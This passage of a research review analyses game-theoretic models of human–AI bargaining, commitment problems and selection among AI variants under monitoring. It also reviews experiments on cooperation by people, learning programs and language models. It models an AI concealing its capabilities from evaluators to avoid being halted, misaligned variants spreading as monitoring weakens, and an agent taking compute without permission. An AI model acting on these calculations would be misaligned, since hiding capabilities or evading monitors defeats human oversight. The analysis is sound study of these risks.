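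An AI with limited goals might leave people alone. Mohseni agrees that humans would then keep what they had before. But they might still want the power to correct the AI, and the AI would accept that only if it cared about them to some extent.

Thompson briefly considers an AI that needs nothing from humans and expects it to have little reason to steal. The AI might still harm them through pollution, but they could pay it to stop. If cleaner production would cost the AI 2 and spare humans a loss of 5, both sides would gain from a payment of 3. But humans would have to offer something the AI wanted and couldn't simply take.

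Yudkowsky doubts that an AI would leave people alone just because it would give up very little by doing so. He imagines superintelligent AIs that surround the Sun with solar collectors. Leaving a gap for sunlight to reach Earth would mean giving up about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's energy, which he compares to $77 out of a fortune of $170 billion. A billionaire won't give $77 to a cause that doesn't interest him merely because he can afford to. Yudkowsky also expects companies to keep building AIs that pursue their goals tenaciously, because those are the most profitable.

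Legal rights of the kind Salib and Goldstein propose would not restore human leverage, because they protect trade that is worth almost nothing to an AI with θ close to 1. To bind such an AI, a law would need an enforcer at least as strong as the AI. Mohseni points out that if the enforcer were another AI, people would depend on how much that AI cared about them.

### Why a stronger AI cannot promise today's terms

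During the transition, while the AI still needs humans, they could use that leverage to demand a promise of good treatment later. But the AI may have no reason to keep the promise once it is stronger. Goldstein's account of this problem builds on James Fearon's in *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995). Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) derives a general condition for when the problem leads to war. Peace breaks down if one side's power grows by more in a single period than the bargaining surplus, which is everything there is to divide minus what the two sides could secure by fighting.

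In the earlier example, war destroys 20 of every 100 units of output and the AI's chance of winning rises from 50% to 90% in a year. If both sides are very patient, the relevant shift is 0.4 × 80 = 32 units a year, which is more than the surplus of 20, so humans fight now. If the AI's chance rose only to 70%, the shift would be 16. The AI could then demand 56 units a year, leaving humans 44, more than the 40 they can expect from fighting now.

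Slower growth also makes peace easier. Suppose the AI's chance of winning rises by ten percentage points a year and reaches 90% after four years, and that the AI gives humans all the output until then. Humans fight now only if

40 > 100(1 − δ_h⁴) + 28δ_h⁴.

This requires δ_h above about 0.96, compared with 0.83 when the whole change takes one year. The AI must also be patient enough to go without for four years.

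In Mohseni's version, humans can halt the transition to a more capable AI instead of fighting. Suppose output is 100, of which humans get 40 and the AI gets 60. A more capable AI would raise output to 300, and both would be better off if humans got 60 and the AI got 240. But humans expect the stronger AI to leave them only 20, so they halt the transition and keep their 40. Compared with the better division, humans lose 20 and the AI loses 180. If the AI could bind itself to leaving humans 60, they would allow the transition. Mohseni notes that any device for binding the AI would have to keep working on an AI that might later outwit it, and recommends building it while humans can still halt the transition.

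Humans can be more likely to halt a transition that could have benefited both sides when the AI cares moderately about people than when it doesn't care at all. Mohseni solves one example for many combinations of later independence and bargaining power. Humans halt such a transition in 65% of cases when α, the AI's degree of concern for people, is 0, in 86% when α is 0.8, and in none when α is 0.998 or more. The moderately aligned AI gives humans better terms at the start, so they have more to lose by continuing the transition.

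Humans also have to know when to halt an AI. If they would halt any AI they knew was highly capable, such an AI has reason to hide its ability. Suppose it values continuing at 10 and evaluators have a 40% chance of noticing the concealment. Hiding is then worthwhile if the act of hiding reduces the AI's payoff by less than 0.6 × 10 = 6. This applies even to an AI that cares about people, as long as it wants to continue, so catching an AI hiding its ability would not show that it was misaligned. Mohseni therefore advises against basing the decision to halt on capability alone.

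### Which AIs spread

Developers copy, modify and retire AI systems, so the goals of the AI population can change even if no single AI changes its goals. Mohseni compares variants that grow in proportion to the resources they keep. Suppose an aligned variant leaves humans 0.3 of its resources and keeps 0.7. A misaligned variant leaves them nothing, but monitors detect it with probability 0.6 and then remove 0.8 of its resources. The expected sanction is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, so the misaligned variant keeps 0.52 on average, less than the aligned variant, and dies out. If monitors detected it with probability 0.3, it would keep 0.76 and spread.

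In general, misaligned variants spread when the expected sanction is smaller than the share that aligned variants give up. Unlike deterrence, this selection effect does not require any AI to care about being punished. An agent like Anchor, which kept offending despite its sanctions, would still become less common relative to better-behaved agents. A sanction can be anything that takes resources from a variant, including a developer retiring it or customers leaving.

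The monitors may themselves be AIs from the same population. If misaligned variants do no monitoring, detection gets worse as they spread. With z as their share of the population, the probability of detection is 0.6(1 − z). The two kinds of variant grow equally fast when

0.8 × 0.6(1 − z) = 0.3,

which gives z = 1 − 0.3/0.48 = 0.375. This is a tipping point.

| Misaligned share z | Chance of detection | Misaligned variant keeps | Aligned variant keeps | Misaligned share |
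|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.42 | 0.664 | 0.7 | shrinks to 0 |
| 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.7 | 0.7 | stays the same |
| 0.4 | 0.36 | 0.712 | 0.7 | grows to 1 |

Aligned variants are easier to displace when they leave more to humans. If they left humans 0.4 instead of 0.3, the tipping point would fall to 1 − 0.4/0.48 ≈ 0.17. Mohseni recommends monitors from outside the population they watch, which would stop detection from falling as misaligned variants spread. Detection could still fall as AIs became better at hiding what they do.

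A single well-aligned AI would not be enough to protect people. Each AI that cares about humans would rather another AI spent resources on them, and those that do spend resources on humans grow more slowly than those that don't. Mohseni proves that if even one AI with resources of its own is insufficiently aligned, the human share eventually falls to x_h or below.

All of this assumes that the variants that keep the most resources spread fastest. Developers might instead copy the AIs that customers like best, which may be the ones that treat them well. If the assumption holds, selection can end the benefits to humans much earlier. Mohseni simulates a population in which 80% of the AIs start with an α of 0.99 or more, while their capability and independence rise and monitoring gets worse. Without selection, the average human payoff falls below its level before AI when θ is about 0.78. With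 fast selection, this happens when θ is about 0.36.

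## Do people and AI systems behave as the models predict?

No experiment has tested the full game of theft, sanction and exit against a powerful AI. In existing studies, people, learning algorithms and language models play for small sums or points, mostly in prisoner's dilemmas between equals. No player can permanently seize everything or move to a rival's territory. These studies can still test three assumptions behind the repeated-game models: that players consider future payoffs, that punishment changes their behavior, and that they are willing to punish.

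### People playing against a chatbot

The first prisoner's dilemma in this reference comes from a laboratory experiment that Anwar and Georgalos ran in Lancaster and Birmingham between March and June 2026. Each of the 234 participants played seven repeated games, with an 80% chance after every round that the game would continue. GPT-5.2 began each game with no memory of earlier ones. Participants received £0.08 for each point they scored in one game, which the software picked at random.

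| Partner | When they could chat | Participants | Rounds in which participants cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | never | 54 | 49% |
| GPT-5.2 | before each game | 72 | 84% |
| GPT-5.2 | before each round | 54 | 85% |
| Another person | before each round | 54 | 76% |

The discount factor of 0.8 was far above the 0.35 needed for cooperation, so full cooperation was an equilibrium in every group. Mutual defection was also an equilibrium, and in the group that could not chat, cooperation broke down in 64% of games. The AI opened with cooperation in at least 98% of those games, and when cooperation broke down, the human had defected first in 99.6% of cases.

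Anwar and Georgalos estimate that 40% of the people in this group defected in every round. Against a partner that punishes defection, that is worth 105 points, or £8.40, while cooperating throughout is worth 150 points, or £12. Still, it could make sense for someone who expected the AI to defect. Let q be the probability, in that person's estimate, that the AI follows grim trigger, and suppose that otherwise it always defects. Following grim trigger is worth

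150q + 68(1 − q),

because a person who cooperates once with a constant defector gets 0 and then 17 per round. Always defecting is worth

105q + 85(1 − q).

Cooperating is better when 45q > 17(1 − q), or q > 0.27. People who always defected therefore either thought the AI was quite unlikely to cooperate or did not look far ahead.

Some participants seem to have learned, as the share of rounds in which both sides cooperated rose from 34% in the first three games to 52% in the last three. Pessimism about the AI may not fully explain why people defected. Anwar and Georgalos cite an earlier study by Karpus and colleagues, in which people expected an AI to cooperate as much as a person would but felt less guilt about exploiting it. In Anwar and Georgalos's own experiment, humans were less reliable than the AI, whereas models of human–AI conflict usually focus on defection by the AI.

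A single chat before each game raised cooperation to 84%. Chatting before every round added only 0.6 percentage points, a difference that could easily be chance. In an earlier experiment by Dvorak and Fehrler, in which people played each other for the same payoffs, moving from a single chat to a chat before every round raised cooperation from 79% to 90%. Anwar and Georgalos suggest that people use later chats to repair broken agreements, and that a partner as cooperative as GPT-5.2 leaves little to repair. In the earlier experiment, one action in ten was also misreported, which would have given players more to discuss.

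Talking doesn't change the payoffs, so it must work by changing what players expect of each other. That fits the folk theorem, under which cooperation between patient players is possible but not guaranteed. It also gives some support to Salib and Goldstein's view that humans and AIs could escape mutual attack by signalling peaceful intentions. But a false promise in this experiment cost the other side at most a few pounds. Promises would be less convincing where one betrayal could be final, since an AI planning an attack would make the same ones.

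### Do players carry out their threats?

People's strategies depended on whether they were playing with a person or the AI. When they could chat before every round, the most common strategy against another person was tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the partner's last move. An estimated 40% used it against people, and none used it against the AI. Against the AI, 40% cooperated whatever it did, compared with 15% against people.

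An AI has no reason to treat such people well, because they never punish it. But these estimates are uncertain, because always cooperating, tit-for-tat and grim trigger all produce the same moves until someone defects, and only 16% of rounds in this group came after a defection.

The experiment also gave people few chances to punish an AI for cheating them, since the reported rates imply that GPT-5.2 defected first in only about 22 of 1,260 games. People punished between 32% and 72% of the time, depending on when they could chat, and for no more than 1.5 rounds on average. GPT-5.2 was much harsher. When it could not chat, it almost always punished, for 2.4 rounds on average.

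Another difference from Thompson's game is that punishing benefits the punisher. A person who answers continued defection with defection gets 17 points instead of 0, whereas humans who sanction Thompson's AI lose C. The experiment therefore can't show whether people would accept a large loss to punish an AI. Many didn't punish a defection even when doing so would have immediately earned them more points, which is a slightly discouraging sign.

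When players could chat before every round, they kept their promises more reliably than they carried out their threats. Those who had promised to cooperate if their partner cooperated kept their word 98% of the time, but those who had threatened to punish a defection did so in only half of the 108 cases in which their partner then defected.

Anwar and Georgalos treat this as evidence about the human participants, but their counts suggest that it is mainly evidence about the AI. In the group concerned, about 560 chat contributions contained a threat, and people wrote only about 14 of them. Most of the 108 threats must therefore have come from GPT-5.2. The figure suggests that what an AI says it will do after a defection is a poor guide to what it does, but it is weak evidence about human resolve.

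### Does a higher discount factor increase cooperation?

The chatbot experiment used only δ = 0.8, so it could not test the effect of patience. *Algorithmic Cooperation* (Kasberger, Martin and colleagues, 2026) used four values of δ and three rewards for mutual cooperation. It compared people with programs that use Q-learning, a simple method of learning by trial and error. The people were 240 new participants in Düsseldorf and Potsdam and players from earlier experiments.

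A Q-learning program keeps a table of estimates. For each possible outcome of the previous round, the table gives the long-run payoff the program expects from cooperating and from defecting. After every round, the program updates the estimate for the action it has just taken:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (payoff now + δ × best estimate for the next round).

Here α sets the speed of learning. The program usually takes the action with the higher estimate but sometimes acts at random, less often as training goes on. Training normally ends when neither program has changed its strategy for 100 million rounds. Kasberger and colleagues then freeze the table and record the next 1,000 rounds. They train 1,000 pairs of programs for each combination of δ and reward.

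Mutual defection pays 25 each. A lone defector gets 50 and the partner 12. Mutual cooperation pays R, which is 32, 40 or 48, so grim trigger can sustain cooperation when

δ ≥ (50 − R)/(50 − 25).

Each cell in the last four columns gives the percentage of choices that were cooperative, first for the programs and then for people.

| R | Lowest δ for cooperation | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.75 | δ = 0.9 | δ = 0.95 |
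|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.72 | 0 / 8 | 0 / 19 | 9 / 36 | 38 / 52 |
| 40 | 0.40 | 0 / 21 | 0.4 / 60 | 39 / 80 | 55 / 83 |
| 48 | 0.08 | 3 / 45 | 31 / 68 | 66 / 89 | 60 / 88 |

This experiment is the most relevant of the experiments here to Thompson's claim that patience encourages restraint, and it broadly supports it. Both people and programs cooperate more as δ rises, except that cooperation falls slightly at the highest reward when δ goes from 0.9 to 0.95.

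The threshold itself predicts behaviour poorly. At R = 40 and δ = 0.75, δ is well above the minimum needed for cooperation to be an equilibrium. By the same calculation as for the chatbot, a player should cooperate if it thinks its partner is more than 27% likely to follow grim trigger. In this case, people cooperated 60% of the time and the programs 0.4%. Kasberger and colleagues point out that people have cooperated all their lives and can guess at each other's intentions, while the programs start with no prior knowledge. A program that cooperates while its partner defects gets 12, the worst payoff in the game, and may well learn not to cooperate.

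The programs also cooperated in ways that have little to do with deterrence. At the highest reward and a δ of 0.9 or more, their most common strategy was to cooperate only after a round of mutual defection. Two programs that follow this rule alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and each averages (48 + 25)/2 = 36.5. A partner that always defected would alternate between 50 and 25, averaging 37.5, so the pattern is not an equilibrium.

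The programs start cooperating by accident. While both are defecting, their estimates of the payoff from defecting can fall below those for cooperating. If both switch at about the same time, they earn 48 and keep cooperating. A player that weighed its future payoffs would notice the gain from defecting.

Training details can matter as much as patience, so two AIs with the same δ and payoffs could behave very differently. When Kasberger and colleagues trained programs that acted at random far more often before settling down, cooperation at δ = 0.95 rose from 60% to about 91% for R = 48 but fell from 38% to about 8% for R = 32. In groups of ten programs that swapped partners after each game, cooperation stayed below 10% unless δ was 0.95 and R was at least 40.

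### Language models playing each other

Language models are trained on text about the prisoner's dilemma, so they don't need millions of rounds to learn to cooperate. *CoopEval* tested six models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, in the prisoner's dilemma and three other games that set self-interest against the common good. It instructed each model to maximise its own points. In single rounds, the recent models nearly always defected, as game theory predicts for players who care only about their own payoff. Only GPT-4o, an older model, often cooperated.

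The study then compared several arrangements that make cooperation an equilibrium. Players could meet the same partner repeatedly, with an 80% chance of another round, or meet changing partners whose past behaviour they could see. In other arrangements, they could let a mediator choose for them under a published rule that depended on who else had delegated, or sign a contract that attached payments to particular actions. The table shows how much of the gain from full cooperation the models achieved. The last column comes from a simulation in which models that earn more become more common.

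| Arrangement | All six models equally common | After higher-earning models spread |
|---|---|---|
| Single round | 7% | 2% |
| Repeated play with one partner | 59% | 99% |
| Changing partners with records | 23% to 32% | not simulated |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 100% |

Contracts did best, which agrees with Salib and Goldstein's argument that enforceable trade can turn conflict into cooperation. But the software carried out every contract automatically, so no model had the chance to break one. The experiment shows that language models can design and accept useful contracts when enforcement is certain. It did not test whether humans could enforce a contract against a powerful AI.

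Competition favours good behaviour only while bad behaviour is unprofitable. It favoured cooperation in *CoopEval* because a model that defects loses its partners' cooperation and so earns less. In Mohseni's simulation, AIs that keep everything for themselves can displace those that share. These misaligned AIs do not need others' cooperation, and they spread if monitors fail to take enough away from them.

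The AI models responded to repetition but little to its likely length. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, changing δ from 0.7 to 0.9 made little difference. This is consistent with the theory, because *CoopEval* tested only values above the threshold for sustaining cooperation. With payoffs of 2 for mutual cooperation, 3 for lone defection and 1 for mutual defection, that threshold is (3 − 2)/(3 − 1) = 0.5, so a δ of 0.4 would have been a better test. When partners changed, however, a lower δ went with more cooperation, which the theory cannot easily explain.

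An earlier version of Kasberger and colleagues' paper did include language models, and their cooperation did not vary with δ or the reward. That test used GPT-3.5, which is far out of date, so the result is weak evidence about current models.

Kang studied how a model has to reason to sustain cooperation. Copies of Qwen 3.5-27B, a small open model, played each other in five games under one of three procedures. In the first, the model chose its move directly. In the second, it predicted its partner's next move and responded to that prediction. In the third, it inferred its partner's whole strategy, simulated how the game would continue under different plans, and picked the best plan.

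The prisoner's dilemma in this study paid 3 each for mutual cooperation, 0 each for mutual defection, and 5 and −5 when only one defected. Cooperation under grim trigger therefore requires δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 0) = 0.4. Kang's prompt suggested a milder strategy that punishes a defection for three rounds and then forgives, and it told the model to expect its partner to follow it. At δ = 0.75, that is still enough to deter. Defecting gains 2 at once. Even a defector that protects itself by defecting during the punishment gets 0 instead of 3 for three rounds, and loses

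3 × (0.75 + 0.75² + 0.75³) ≈ 5.2.

Kang measured how often play matched the suggested cooperation in rounds 190 to 200, over 20 runs. The rate was 99.5% for the planning procedure and 0% for both predicting the next move and choosing directly. When the model had to learn the payoffs from noisy results, the rates were 73% for planning, 15% for predicting the next move, and 0% for choosing directly. The models that failed to cooperate had mostly settled into mutual defection, which is also an equilibrium.

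These results support the assumption of forward-looking choice only for an AI that plans ahead. Much of the planning came from the procedure Kang built around the model, and the prompt had already named the cooperative strategy. The results also don't test the 0.75 discount factor, because the 75% chance of continuing applied only after 200 guaranteed rounds in every game. Since this minimum was known in advance, the model's incentive to cooperate was stronger than δ = 0.75 implies for most of the rounds Kang scored.

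### When punishment has a price

In the games so far, a player punishes by withdrawing cooperation. Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, had language models play a game in which enforcing rules directly reduces the enforcer's own payoff. One agent plays an AI developer, who follows safety rules or cheats. Another plays a regulator, who enforces the rules or does nothing. A third plays a user, who adopts or refuses the developer's product. Refusal works somewhat like exit, since it removes the income of both the developer and the regulator.

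If the user adopts the product, a developer that follows the rules gets 3.5. A developer that cheats gets 4 if the regulator does nothing and 2.5 if the regulator enforces the rules. The developer should therefore follow the rules if it expects enforcement at least a third of the time, because cheating would then get it at most 4 − 1.5/3 = 3.5 on average.

The regulator's incentives are weaker. Enforcement lowers its payoff by 0.5 in one version and 5 in the other, and punishing a cheat lowers it by another 0.5. The regulator gains only if the government's reward for catching a cheat is above 1 in the first version or 5.5 in the second. Humans face the same problem in Thompson's game when C is above H. In a standard evolutionary model of the regulator's game, users usually trust, developers cheat and regulators don't enforce the rules.

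GPT-4o behaved differently in single rounds. As the regulator, it enforced the rules more often than the evolutionary model predicts, especially when the reward was high. As the user, it mostly refused to adopt the product, and as the developer, it sometimes complied and sometimes cheated.

Buscemi and colleagues also let users see the regulator's reputation and refuse the product if the regulator was lax. A regulator that does nothing then gets 0, while one that enforces the rules against a compliant developer gets 4 minus the cost of enforcement. At a cost of 0.5, the regulator now does better by enforcing, even without a reward. Colin's threat to Rowena became credible for the same reason, since failing to punish lowers the punisher's own payoff. GPT-4o agents moved towards trust, enforcement and compliance under this rule, but agents based on Mistral Large ended up with little trust.

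Both language models are old, and a language model playing a regulator may not act like a government deciding whether to harm its own economy. The experiment still gives some support to the idea that willingness to punish depends on incentives. It also casts doubt on the assumption that payoffs alone determine the outcome, because the two language models behaved so differently when facing the same payoffs.

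### Whose patience do the experiments measure?

δ has a different meaning in each kind of experiment, and in laboratory experiments with people it is the chance of another round. Sessions averaged less than 40 minutes in the experiment by Anwar and Georgalos and had a two-hour limit in the new experiments by Kasberger and colleagues. Participants therefore needed little patience in the ordinary sense, though they lost real money if cooperation collapsed. These experiments show whether people respond to the prospect of future dealings, but not how a government would weigh a loss today against safety in ten years.

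In a Q-learning program, δ is a number the researcher sets in the formula for updating the table. It affects what the program learns, but the trained program only looks up its next move in the table, so lowering δ from 0.95 to 0.5 after training would not change how it plays. A calculating AI of the kind Thompson describes, by contrast, would change its behaviour as soon as its prospects changed, for example when it learned that its owner planned to replace it.

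Researchers usually set δ for a language model with a sentence in the prompt. The model doesn't benefit from the points, and its own goals don't depend on whether there is another round. It may cooperate because it calculates that cooperating earns more points, or because its training data contain many discussions of repeated games in which patient players cooperate. Either way, the test measures how the model plays on behalf of a player with that δ. The same model could play a patient trader well even if training had given it no goal beyond finishing the current task.

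Measurements of language models' time preferences don't fill this gap, because they also come from hypothetical choices. To measure an AI's own patience, an experiment would have to affect something the AI already pursues, and leave δ out of the prompt. Suppose an agent is working on a long task that needs computing power. If it takes one extra hour now without permission, it will lose two hours n steps later. It should refrain if 2δⁿ > 1. An agent that refrained when the loss came after five steps, but took the hour when the loss came after ten, would have a δ between 0.5^(1/5) ≈ 0.87 and 0.5^(1/10) ≈ 0.93 per step. If its choices followed no such pattern, a discount factor would be the wrong way to describe them.
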